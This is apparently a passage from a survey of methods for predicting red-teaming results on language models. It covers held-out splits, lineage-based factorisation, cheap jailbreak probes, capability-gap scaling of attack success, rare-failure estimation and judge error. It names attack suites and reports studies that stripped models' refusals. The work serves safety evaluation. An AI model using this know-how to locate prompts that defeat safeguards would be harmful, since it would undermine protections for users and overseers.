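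Shared templates cause the same problem. Many red-team prompts put a request inside a reusable template, so 20 templates and 50 requests make 1,000 prompts. If we hide a random fifth of them, each hidden prompt shares its template with about 39 training prompts and its request with about 15. The predictor can then add a template effect to a request effect, using the text only to identify the template and the request.

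The split should match the kind of new prompts we expect. Hiding four whole templates tests new templates with familiar requests, and hiding ten whole requests tests new requests in familiar templates. To test prompts that are new in both respects, we hide both sets. We fit on the 640 prompts that use neither a hidden template nor a hidden request, test on the 40 that combine the two, and discard the 320 that use only one.

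Real logs seldom come with template labels, but we can build groups by linking any two prompts that come from the same source or whose embeddings are closer than some threshold. We then keep each group on one side of the split. Paraphrases and translations belong in the same group as the original. When Zhang and colleagues hid a language, they left the other nine versions of each prompt in the table, which suited their question. Splitting by harm category is coarser, and is useful if testers expect to move into a new area of harm.

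One prompt family makes up 51% of the dialogues, so hiding it also removes about half the training data. A lower score could then come from either the unfamiliar prompts or the smaller training set. Fitting a second predictor to a random half of the data shows how much of the drop is due to size alone.

### Datasets the predictor has never seen

Hiding whole datasets is a stricter version of the same test. Kashani, Mendelson and Nemcovsky (2025), in *Representing LLMs in Prompt Semantic Task Space*, ran it on 112 language models and more than 80 benchmarks, measuring whether each model completed a task correctly. They give each model its own list of weights and predict success from the dot product of those weights and the prompt's embedding. This is the factor model again, except that the prompt's text fixes its latent factors in advance. They compute the weights by regularised least squares,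 so adding a new model takes no lengthy training run.

They compared this rule with a five-nearest-neighbour average and with EmbedLLM, a neural network that learns a joint representation of models and prompts. The table gives AUCs with the larger of two embeddings. In the first column, the test prompts could come from the same datasets as the training prompts, while in the second they came from other datasets. The third column covers 92 fine-tuned versions of T5, an older model, on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks.

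| Predictor | Familiar datasets | Unseen datasets | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five nearest neighbours | 0.729 | 0.640 | 0.530 |
| EmbedLLM | 0.771 | 0.685 | 0.477 |
| Linear rule for each model | 0.774 | 0.698 | 0.614 |

On unseen datasets, the linear rule loses 28% of its lead over guessing and the neighbour average loses 39%. The neighbour average probably loses more because its five nearest prompts are no longer close. The linear rule beats EmbedLLM by only 0.013 on unseen datasets, which is less than the scores varied between the ten repetitions. On BIG-Bench Hard without a worked example in the prompt, EmbedLLM's ranking was slightly worse than chance.

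The AUC seems to pool all the models. If so, part of it comes from knowing which models are strong, and because strong models tend to stay strong on a new dataset, the drop in AUC understates how much less useful the prompt text becomes. The correlation between predicted and actual benchmark scores fell only from 0.95 to 0.88, so the linear rule still predicted averages well, though its predictions for single prompts got noticeably worse.

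In *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, Shang, Tang and He (2026) let several latent factors depend on a question's text, whereas the amortised Rasch model has only one difficulty per question. They tested their method on 11 of the 22 HELM datasets, using one AUC to measure how well it ranks models on a fixed question and another to measure how well it ranks questions for a fixed model. A red-teamer choosing new prompts for a particular model needs the second kind of ranking.

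Both AUCs were high when training and test questions came from the same dataset. Across datasets, the ranking of models carried over in several cases, but the AUC for ranking questions fell close to 0.5. Shang and colleagues report the 90th percentile of each AUC, which only one model or question in ten exceeds. Where that percentile is near 0.5 for ranking questions, the ranking is near chance or worse for about nine models in ten.

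The same choice of percentile makes the ranking of models look better than it is. If 5 of 67 models get a question wrong, random guesses produce an AUC above 0.67 about a tenth of the time. Ranking models also doesn't necessarily require the question's text, since the amortised Rasch model puts them in the same order for every question. Good transfer on this measure can therefore occur simply because the better models remained better.

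Neither study holds out whole families of red-team prompts. Zhang and colleagues found one dominant factor on MultiJail, so refusals may carry over between kinds of harm more easily than skill does from mathematics to law. But that factor describes how robustness varies between models, and doesn't show that a predictor trained on one family of prompts can identify the dangerous prompts in another.

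### Choosing and generating new prompts

Predicted difficulties let an adaptive test use prompts that have never been tried. If a prediction is off by one unit, the test loses little information. Under the Rasch model, a prompt expected to cause failure half the time gives 0.20 units of information instead of 0.25. Errors shared by a whole family of prompts are a bigger risk because they bias the score and, unlike independent errors, don't average out over many prompts. If every prompt in a new family is one unit more dangerous than predicted, the tested model's estimated robustness comes out one unit too low, however many prompts from that family the test sends. HELM's adaptive tests avoid this risk by using difficulties that the researchers calibrated from replies in advance.

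Truong, Tu and colleagues also use the predictor to generate new questions because, they argue, adaptive testing needs a large bank to choose from. In their simulations on AIR-Bench, 31 prompts chosen from the full bank of 4,985 reached a reliability of 95%, while a bank of 50 prompts never did.

They first fine-tuned a language model to write a question for a given dataset and difficulty. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, giving a higher reward the closer the question's predicted difficulty was to the requested one. For each request, they generated 64 candidates and kept the closest. The average gap between predicted and requested difficulty was 0.12 on training requests and 0.15 on test requests, nearly ten times smaller than with fine-tuning alone.

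These gaps measure agreement with the predictor, because no model had answered the questions. The reported gap can be zero even if the predictor is 1.5 units off on a candidate. Searching through 64 candidates may make this worse, since some will match the request only because of a prediction error. For example, a request for an unusually dangerous prompt can return an ordinary one that the predictor overrates.

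The researchers collected replies from 35 models to two generated AIR-Bench banks of 1,000 prompts each. For the eight models kept out of calibration, abilities estimated from the original and generated prompts correlated at 0.81, but with so few models the 95% interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.96. For the other 27 models, they report a correlation of 0.96 between abilities estimated from the original prompts alone and from the original and generated prompts combined, but both estimates use the original prompts.

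Both correlations concern the models' abilities and rely on prompt difficulties estimated from the replies. They suggest that the generated prompts measure something similar to the originals, but don't show whether each prompt had the requested difficulty. Comparing each prompt's requested difficulty with the one fitted to its verdicts could test this using the same replies.

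## Models nobody has tested: parentage, cheap probes and extrapolation

Researchers can use a prompt's wording when they have no verdicts on it, but a new model has no wording to analyse. To predict how a new model will do before testing it in full, they have used the models it descends from, its results on a quick test, and its general capability. These sources differ most when a developer has retrained the model to refuse more, or less, than its relatives do.

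### Pulling relatives together

Many open models descend from other models. A developer may fine-tune an existing model (train it further on a smaller set of examples) or merge several by combining their parameters. Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, build these links into a matrix factorisation. They add a penalty to the usual loss, in which m is a model's list of latent factors and u and v run over all the models:

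$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{u,v} A_{uv}\,\lVert m_u - m_v\rVert^2$$

where A is 1 if one of the two models descends directly from the other and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the strength. The sum counts every link twice, so each link costs λ times the squared distance between the two lists. A similar penalty pulls each prompt towards the 20 prompts with the most similar text.

For a model without any verdicts, only the penalties determine the factors. Suppose it has k tested relatives, whose factors we hold fixed, and the ordinary regularisation adds κ‖m‖². The total is smallest at

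$$m = \frac{\lambda\,(m_1 + \dots + m_k)}{k\lambda + \kappa}$$

If κ is small compared with λ, this is close to the average of the relatives' factors. Without the lineage penalty, m would be zero and the prediction for every prompt would be 50%.

Tamura and colleagues tested the method on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which publicly lists open models' results on six capability benchmarks. The table below gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores for untested models. One experiment covered 18 descendants of Qwen 2.5-7B, and the other covered 200 models of all kinds.

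| Predictor | Qwen descendants | All kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Factorisation with lineage penalty | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Average of the relatives' results | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Neural network with model descriptions | 0.46 | 0.26 |

With 18 models, a correlation of 0.72 has a 95% interval of about 0.38 to 0.89, so the ranking of the methods in the first column is uncertain. The second column is more reliable, and it shows the factorisation doing only slightly better than averaging the relatives.

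The neural network in the comparison above comes from an earlier paper by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models* (2024). They collected the scores of 72 models on 29 tasks, with 56% of the table filled, and added up to 12 facts about each model, such as its family, size and amount of training data. The network uses these facts and latent factors to predict a model's missing score on a whole task, whereas Tamura and colleagues predict single answers. In the comparison, the network was at a disadvantage because it had only three facts per model, and two of them were the same for every Qwen descendant. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also found that published scores for the same model on the same task could differ by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Red-team records pooled from several teams are likely to show similar disagreements.

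Tamura and colleagues claim a gain of up to 7–10 percentage points in correlation over standard matrix factorisation, but their two main experiments don't include standard factorisation, so the table above can't confirm this. The closest comparison is their tuning of λ, where the AUC for single questions stayed at about 0.62–0.63 as λ rose from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³. For models that already have verdicts, a λ of 10⁻⁹ is practically ordinary factorisation, so a flat curve suggests that the penalty adds little. A flat curve is uninformative for untested models, because changing λ in the formula for m rescales the factors without changing their direction or the order of the prompts.

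The method did work well with sparse tables. Among the Qwen descendants, it needed 50–100 verdicts per training model to match the other two predictors' performance with more than 500.

### A child retrained for safety

The penalty treats every parent-child link alike, a limitation Tamura and colleagues acknowledge. A child model that learned to refuse harmful requests starts from its parent's factors, just as one that learned a new writing style does. Tamura and colleagues did not test any children retrained for safety, but we can work out what would happen.

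Suppose a parent fails prompts of a certain difficulty 50% of the time, and retraining brings the child's rate down to 10%. Suppose also that the penalty is as strong as a normal prior on the child's robustness, centred on the parent's, with a standard deviation of 1. The child's predicted failure rate is 50% before any trials, 22% after ten trials with one failure, and 12% after a hundred trials with ten failures. The opposite change is more dangerous. If the parent fails 10% of the time and fine-tuning has raised the child's rate to 50%, ten trials with five failures raise the prediction only from 10% to 34%.

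Both changes are realistic. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, fine-tuned 22 open models to remove their refusals. The models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, changed by at most four percentage points. A parent model's record would therefore have predicted its fine-tuned version's exam score very well but its refusals very badly.

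The leaderboard results also support this. Among the Qwen descendants, the average score of a model's relatives correlated with its own score at 0.61 on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, and at 0.43 on GPQA, a test of specialist knowledge. The correlation was 0.18 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. Refusing is probably more like following instructions than like having specialist knowledge, since developers adjust both refusal and instruction following in the last stages of training.

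One could give safety-retrained children a weaker link to their parents, and Tamura and colleagues suggest weighted links as future work. This requires knowing how the developer trained the child. Model cards for open models sometimes include that information, but commercial developers often keep it private. Measuring the child directly doesn't require it.

### A five-minute test for a six-day one

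Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, asked whether a test that takes little compute can predict the result of one that takes much more. The larger test combines six attack methods: AmpleGCG, AutoDAN, BEAST, GCG, HumanJailbreaks and PAIR. Together, the methods make 727 attempts at each of 300 harmful requests. A model fails on a request if two automatic judges both classify the reply to any attempt as harmful. The test made more than seven million attempts across 33 open models.

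The comparison covered three probes that need little compute: sending each harmful request once without any attack, prefilling, and embedding-space attacks. The full suite takes 1,731 seconds per request on one H100 graphics processor, or about six days for all 300 requests. The bare requests take about a second each, or five minutes in total.

Of the three probes, the bare requests best reproduced the full suite's ranking of the models. Across model families, failure rates on the bare requests had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with those under the full suite, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two probes. Among variants of Llama 3 8B, the bare requests' rank correlation was at least as high as that of either other probe.

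Bare requests are enough to rank models, but they are much worse at predicting a model's failure rate on the full suite. Most models failed on fewer than 5% of the bare requests, and the exceptions failed almost every time on the full suite. The differences between moderately and highly robust models therefore all fall within a few percentage points, and among the Llama 3 8B variants the linear correlation was only 0.62. The other probes produce more failures and give a better straight-line fit. To estimate a rate from bare requests, a tester has to fit a conversion curve on models that have been through the full suite.

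When failure rates are low, the probe also needs a minimum number of requests. A model that fails 2% of bare requests has a 36% chance of passing all 50 in a random sample, which would tie it with every other model that passed them all. With fewer than 50 requests, Beyer and colleagues got better rankings from embedding-space attacks. They expect the number of requests needed to grow as models become more robust.

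A probe tests the child model directly, so it can pick up the effects of retraining that parentage misses. Beyer and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a method for making models more robust, and stopped after different numbers of steps between 1 and 300. The probes' failure rates generally rose and fell with the failure rate under the full suite. This is the most useful result for a developer who has to choose between versions of one model. But a developer could train a model on the bare requests, which would make its probe results look excellent without improving its full-suite results as much.

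### How many families lie behind 0.94

The 33 models are far from independent. The researchers trained about a dozen of them from one Llama 3 8B model, and several more are other developers' versions of the same model or of Mistral 7B. Beyer and colleagues count six families, and two of these, Gemma 2 and Qwen, have one model each.

The correlation of 0.94 has a rough 95% interval of 0.88 to 0.97 if we treat the 33 models as unrelated, and 0.54 to 0.99 if we treat each family as one observation. The appropriate interval lies between these, because models in the same family are related but still differ. For a new developer's first model, the wider interval is the better guide. The models were also small, mostly under ten billion parameters. Nobody held out a family, fitted a conversion curve on the rest and measured the error.

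Replies a model has already given elsewhere might also serve as a probe. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) describes a way to compare models using embeddings of their replies, even if the models answered different prompts. The method would suit red-team logs, where models share few prompts, but the paper tests it on benchmark scores.

### The gap between attacker and target

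Capability is the easiest side information to get, since most developers publish exam scores. Panfilov and colleagues used it to predict attack success. They had 22 language models without refusals attack 29 target models, for more than 600 pairs in total, using four methods (PAIR, TAP, PAP and Crescendo). For each pair, they measured the share of 50 HarmBench requests on which at least one of up to 25 attempts succeeded, and kept the highest share among the four methods.

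If the attacker's MMLU-Pro score is s and the target's is t, both as fractions, the capability gap is the difference in log-odds:

$$\delta = \ln\frac{s}{1-s} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}, \qquad \text{log-odds of attack success} = k\,\delta + b$$

Panfilov and colleagues fitted k and b for each target separately. The slope k describes how quickly success rises as the attacker gets stronger, and b is the log-odds of success when attacker and target are equally capable.

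For Llama 3.1 8B as the target, which scores 0.41, the fit gives k = 1.45 and b = −0.43. The strongest attacker, Qwen 2.5 72B, scores 0.62, so the gap in log-odds is 0.85 and the predicted attack success rate is 69%. Vicuna 7B scores 0.21, so its gap is −0.96 and its predicted success rate is 14%. An attacker with the same score as the target would succeed on 39% of the requests.

On the log-odds scale, these lines explain between 41% and 81% of the variation for each target. These percentages measure how well the lines fit the data used to draw them, not how well they predict new results. The lines explain only 44–47% of the variation for o3, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are all more capable than any attacker and are the targets where a reliable fit would be most useful.

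To test the method on new targets, Panfilov and colleagues combined each family's lines into one curve and compared it with models outside the family. They report that the Qwen 2.5 curve closely matched the closed frontier models. A rough check using the published values of k and b gives an average success rate of 18% for the seven Qwen lines at a gap of −2, and rates of 11–23% for the lines fitted to the five closed models. The agreement is looser at a gap of −1, where the Qwen average is 54% and the closed models range from 29% to 57%.

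It is hard to know which family's curve to use. Six of the Llama 3 models (all but the 8B version of the original release) give an average of 7% at a gap of −2, less than half of what the closed models' own lines give. Nobody could have told from exam scores that the closed models would behave like Qwen rather than Llama. The good match is therefore evidence that a curve of this shape can apply to stronger models, but it overstates how well a tester would do if they had to pick the curve in advance.

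The three sizes of Llama 2 and the 8B version of Llama 3 do not fit the pattern at all. Llama 2 13B scores only 0.26 on MMLU-Pro. When Qwen 2.5 72B is the attacker, the line for Llama 3.1 8B would predict a success rate of 86% against Llama 2 13B, but Llama 2 13B's own line gives 10%. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that Llama 2's safety training made it refuse too much, including some harmless requests, and that Llama 3 8B was trained to resist attacks. They excluded these four models when they reported that a target's capability explains 83% of the variation in its worst-case attack success rate.

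These exceptions show that b reflects the target's safety training. Estimating it requires results from attacks on the target or on a model with similar training. Capability alone can't predict how well a model will resist attacks if its developer put unusually high or low effort into training it to refuse.

In the formula, the gap grows when the attacker improves, even if the target stays the same. A failure rate measured with a weak attacker can therefore be too low for a stronger one, and the release of a capable open model can make every earlier rate out of date.

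### From one number to a row of predictions

Lineage factors give a separate prediction for each prompt, while probes and capability gaps give only an overall failure rate for the model. If the table already holds the prompts' difficulties, we can turn that rate into predictions for individual prompts by finding the robustness θ at which the average predicted failure rate equals it.

Suppose a probe and its conversion curve predict an overall failure rate of 30% on three prompts with difficulties of −2, 0 and 2. Under the Rasch model, θ must then be 1.35, which gives predicted failure rates of 3%, 21% and 66% for the three prompts.

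Here the probe sets the model's overall failure rate, and the other models' results set the ranking of prompts. This is sensible because prompt averages ranked the cells best when the ten-language study held out a whole model family. The conversion makes sense only if the probe's number and the table refer to the same kind of trial. For example, the share of requests on which at least one of 727 attempts succeeds is not the average failure rate of a single prompt. None of these studies tested predictions made this way.

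### Models beyond the range of the record

A new model is often better than all the tested ones. The adaptive tests described earlier split their models at random, so the fitted data usually included both weaker and stronger models than the held-out one. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) also tried a split by strength in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*.

Their main method selects a tenth of a benchmark's questions, favoring those whose results on earlier models best predict the full score and overlap least with one another. A regression then estimates a new model's full score from its answers to these questions. They compared this method with several alternatives on seven capability datasets from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using 30 earlier models each time. In the ordinary test, these models covered the whole range of scores. In the harder tests, they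 came from the weakest 70% or the weakest 50%, and the test models were always the top 30%. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in percentage points.

| Method | Whole range | Weakest 70% | Weakest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen questions with regression | 1.9 | 8.6 | 11.4 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets, with regression | 2.3 | 8.5 | 11.2 |
| IRT mixture from tinyBenchmarks | 2.4 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
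| One question per cluster | 4.9 | 10.1 | 11.7 |
| Average of a random sample | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Bias-corrected random sample | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

The method with the smallest error in the first column has one of the largest in the last. The error of a plain random sample hardly changes across the columns, and for the strongest models it is smaller than that of every other method except the bias-corrected estimator, which has the same form as CollabEval's. The estimator's advantage over the random sample is uncertain because their 95% intervals overlap.

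The chosen questions also rank models less accurately when the earlier models come from the weakest half. They put 24% of pairs of models in the wrong order, compared with 8% when the earlier models come from the whole range. The random sample gets 12% of pairs wrong in both cases.

The errors are mostly systematic. For the chosen questions in the last column, the average absolute error is 10.5 points, almost as large as the root-mean-square error of 11.4. If the errors had been normally distributed around zero, the average absolute error would have been about 9. The predictions for most of the strong models must therefore have been off by a similar amount. Bowyer and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which regression predicts scores that are too low for the best models and too high for the worst.

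The regression weights come from a population that the new model doesn't belong to. Suppose the earlier models fail 20–60% of a large pool of red-team prompts, and 25 of the prompts separate them well. The fit might predict a failure rate of 15% for a model that passes all 25. New models that fail 2% and 8% of the pool could both pass all 25, and the fit would predict 15% for both. The 25 don't include the prompts that would separate these two models, because those prompts didn't help distinguish the earlier models.

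The clustering method Anchor Points goes wrong in a slightly different way. It groups prompts by the earlier models' results, tests one prompt from each group and weights the result by the group's size. If every earlier model failed the same 200 prompts in a pool of 1,000, the method treats all 200 as identical and tests only one. Suppose a safer model fails half of them. Those failures add 10 percentage points to its overall failure rate, but the estimate adds either 0 or 20, depending on which prompt the method picked.

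A random sample uses no weights from earlier models, and the bias-corrected estimator learns its weights from the new model's own answers. The IRT mixture probably extrapolates better than the regressions because θ can take values outside the earlier models' range, but its predictions still depend on item parameters estimated from weaker models' answers.

Prediction error rose much less when new models came from an unfamiliar family than when their scores fell outside the familiar range. When Bowyer and colleagues held out one family at a time, such as Qwen or Llama, but kept the range of scores, their main method's error stayed at 1.9 points and the IRT mixture's rose from 2.3 to 2.6. Each new model had still answered a tenth of the questions, so this result doesn't apply to a model without any trials.

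These tests measured capability, and a more capable model is not always more robust. For red-teaming, it matters whether the new model's failure rate lies outside the recorded range. The regression will tend to predict too many failures for a model that is safer than all the others, which wastes testing effort, and too few for one that is less safe than all the others, such as a child model without refusals.

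## What one cell measures: rare failures, numbers of attempts and judge error

All the methods so far predict untried cells from tried ones. But the verdicts in a tried cell only give an estimate of its failure rate. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how many replies the testers collected, how they counted them, and how often the judge was wrong.

### Five safe replies

If a model fails a prompt with probability p, the chance of five safe replies in a row is (1 − p)⁵. That chance is 5% when p is about 45%, so five safe replies rule out only failure rates above about 45% (a one-sided 95% bound). Ruling out rates above 1% takes 299 safe replies in a row per prompt, or almost 300,000 replies to test one model on 1,000 prompts.

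Results from other cells can make a rate of 45% implausible, but the estimate then depends mostly on the fitted model, and five replies are too few to test it well. A cell with a true failure rate of 2% gives five safe replies 90% of the time, and a cell with a true rate of 10% does so 59% of the time.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much testing a single reply can miss. They sent the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, to five small open models without any attack. For each request, they took one greedy reply, in which the model always picks its most likely next word, and 10,000 randomly sampled replies. The table gives the share of requests with at least one reply judged harmful.

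| Model | One greedy reply | 10,000 sampled replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of replies also changed which of two models failed on more requests. The larger Llama model failed on fewer requests than Qwen at first, but on more after 1,000 replies per request, presumably because its failures were spread over more requests, with fewer on each.

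Judge errors could explain some of the increase. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, a model that never failed would still appear to fail 63% of the requests after 10,000 replies to each. The result for Olmo limits this explanation, because if the errors are spread evenly, the judge can't have flagged more than about one in 50,000 of Olmo's safe replies. It may have made more mistakes on other models' replies.

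### A hundred attempts

With K independent attempts, the probability of at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

A failure rate of 1% per attempt therefore becomes 63% over 100 attempts.

Attempts are often not independent. Many attack programs revise the prompt after each refusal, so later attempts depend on earlier replies and may be more likely to work. Within one conversation, the model's earlier refusals are part of the text it responds to. With a fixed random seed, the model may return the same reply to all 100 attempts, which then give no more information than one. Testers may also stop at the first success, which makes the number of attempts depend on the outcome.

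Using an average rate in the formula can also give a wrong answer. Suppose 100 prompts have an average failure rate of 1%, and we try each prompt 100 times. If every prompt has a rate of 1%, we expect about 63 of them to fail at least once. If one prompt always fails and the other 99 never do, only one will. The average is the same in both cases, so to predict the result of repeated attempts we need to know how failure rates vary across the prompts.

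### Which prompts to run again

Nobody can run every prompt hundreds of times, so it would help to know which apparently safe prompts deserve more runs. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tried to predict this from the prompts' text. They sent all 5,694 AIR-Bench 2024 prompts to two small models five times, and then 150 times in a separate run.

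| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies in 5 runs | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe replies in 150 runs | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure in 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure in 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |
| Hidden failures | 790 of 4,923 | 214 of 5,610 |

A hidden failure is a prompt with no failure in the first five runs and at least one in the separate 150. The average failure rate hardly changed between the two sets of runs, but the number of prompts known to produce a failure doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. Five runs per prompt are plenty for estimating a model's average failure rate on a benchmark of this size, but far too few for identifying all the prompts it can fail on.

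To find the hidden failures, Broadwater and Broadwater trained a predictor on the verdicts from the first five runs. It consists of 120 small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. The main version uses each prompt's embedding and 35 features of its text, such as length and readability. A fuller version adds the benchmark's own labels and features from a similarity graph, which links every prompt to its 20 nearest neighbours. They always tested the predictor on whole risk categories held out from training.

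They then ranked the prompts with no failure so far and checked how many hidden failures were in the top 10%.

| Ranking | Qwen (493 prompts) | Gemma (561 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order (expected) | 79 | 21 |
| Longest prompt first | 65 | 35 |
| Share of 20 nearest neighbours that had failed | 183 | 39 |
| Similarity to the five nearest failed prompts | 190 | 36 |
| Logistic regression on embedding and text | 129 | 33 |
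| Trees on embedding and text | 201 | 40 |
| Trees on graph features only | 177 | 27 |
| Trees on all features | 198 | 44 |

The main version found 2.5 times as many hidden failures as random choice for Qwen and 1.9 times as many for Gemma. But it found only 11 more than the better neighbour ranking for Qwen, and one more for Gemma. With the labels and the graph added, it found four more for Gemma and three fewer for Qwen. Broadwater and Broadwater did not test whether such differences exceed chance, and they call their comparison of feature sets exploratory. Nearly all of the gain over random choice comes from rerunning the prompts that resemble known failures first, which needs no training.

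Every ranking in the table, including the random one, uses 150 replies for each chosen prompt. With the same total number of replies, a tester could send all 4,923 of Qwen's unresolved prompts 15 more times. This would catch a prompt with a 10% failure rate about 79% of the time and one with a 2% failure rate about 26% of the time. The main ranking recovered 25% of Qwen's hidden failures. Spreading the replies evenly might therefore find more failures, unless most of the hidden ones have rates well below 2%. The ranking makes more sense when a tester wants to find very rare failures.

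The judge was GPT-4o-mini. One of the researchers scored 200 replies without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with it on 80% of them. The reported precision and recall imply that the judge flagged 90 of the 200 replies as failures, that the researcher agreed on 73 of these, and that the judge missed 23 others that the researcher scored as failures.

About one in five flagged replies was therefore a false alarm. If that share held for Qwen's 150 runs and the false alarms fell evenly across prompts, 88% of the prompts would have at least one. But only 27% had any flagged reply, so the judge's mistakes must have been concentrated on certain prompts. Running those prompts more often doesn't average out the mistakes. A predictor trained on the verdicts would also learn to find prompts whose replies mislead the judge, and the 150-run test would count those prompts as successes, because the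 same judge scored it.

### The worst of 90,000 prompts

After release, a model receives far more prompts than it was tested on. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts how dangerous the worst of these prompts will be, using a small set of prompts from the same source.

They start from each tested prompt's failure rate, which they call its elicitation probability. In most of their misuse tests, they picked one harmful answer for each topic and calculated its probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word, instead of estimating the failure rate by sampling. This method can detect rates too small to find by sampling, but it misses every other wording of the same answer and requires access to the model's internal probabilities.

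Suppose the ten highest failure rates among 1,000 tested prompts are all at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the highest is one in ten thousand (10⁻⁴). The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, between the top 1 in 100 prompts and the top 1 in 1,000. The method assumes that it falls by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then have an exponent of about −2.7, a failure rate of 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 should have a rate of 1.7%.

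In the actual method, Jones and colleagues convert each failure rate p to a score

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

and fit a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of the number of prompts. The line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples. They compared it with a baseline that fits a normal distribution to all the scores, not just the highest.

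Forecasts of the rate for the worst of 90,000 prompts, made from 900 prompts, were within a factor of ten of the true rate 86% of the time. Across all combinations of sample size and model, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for the baseline. The other 28% must therefore have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline, which matters because a developer who relies on a low forecast may release a model too early.

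A smaller test came closer to ordinary red-teaming. The researchers sampled 100 or more replies to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a keyword from the harmful answer. Forecasts of the worst rate were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. The researchers also used the forecasts to decide whether to spend a budget on prompts from an expensive model or on many more prompts from a cheaper one. Choosing by forecast gave the better option in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast-based choice was right 79% of the time.

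Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, describes extrapolating from a few thousand queries to millions, but the tests of the worst prompt stop at 90,000 queries. The tests also apply only if later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones, so they don't cover attackers who change their prompts after seeing what the model refuses. The forecast concerns the most dangerous prompt in a larger set but doesn't identify that prompt, so it can't be used to fill any particular cell.

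### Estimating a rate too low to sample

When we can't calculate a failure rate from word probabilities, we have to estimate it by sampling, and Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to do this with fewer samples. They make a less safe version of the model by shifting its internal activations, sample replies from that version, and weight each harmful reply by how much less likely the original model is to give it. If the original gives a reply once in 10,000 times and the altered version gives it once in ten, that reply counts as 0.001 of a failure. Averaging the weights over all samples, with harmless replies counted as zero, gives an unbiased estimate of the original's failure rate. On StrongREJECT, 1,000 such samples gave estimates close to those from 10,000 ordinary ones for most requests.

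In their estimates, harmless-looking rewrites of a request changed the failure rate by several orders of magnitude. A cell covers only one wording, so even an exact rate for it is weak evidence about the rate for another wording.

In a forum post, Pernice and Aranguri describe an alternative that also needs a less safe variant. They blend the word scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version whose refusals have been removed, and measure how often different blends comply with a request. The logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as the blend approaches the original. If a half-and-half blend complies 40% of the time and a blend with 70% of the original complies 4% of the time, extending the line gives a predicted rate of 0.13% for the original.

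They tested this on HarmBench requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100. They also sampled 100,000 replies to each request to find which ones the model would comply with at least once. Their method distinguished those requests from the rest as well as ordinary sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer replies.

The researchers measured the 30-fold saving by AUC, which measures ranking. They present the method as a way to estimate how often a model fails, but the post gives no average error for the estimated rates. They tested only one model, with four billion parameters, and warn that the straight line is an observed regularity that may not hold elsewhere. The method also beat importance sampling, but only a simple version that drew every sample from the variant without refusals. Angell and colleagues reduce the error by tuning their altered model to stay close to the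 original. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, found that importance sampling beat a different kind of extrapolation in small models.

Both methods require the model's weights or at least its word probabilities. A red-teamer who can only send prompts to a commercial model can't use them and has to count replies.

### When two rates measure different things

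Combining records from several teams adds another difficulty, because their rates may not measure the same thing. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates have this problem. They treat each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacker may have, and what the attacker is allowed to do. A comparison is valid if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and the observed rates measure them accurately (measurement validity). For example, comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another violates the first condition, however many patients take part.

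Their main example is a study that reported success rates against Llama 2 13B of 89% for an attack called Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. For Generation Exploitation, the testers collected 392 replies to each request and counted a success if the reply that a scoring model rated highest was harmful. For GCG, they collected one reply per request. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of producing a harmful reply, 392 attempts have a 98% chance of producing at least one, so the two percentages don't show which attack is better.

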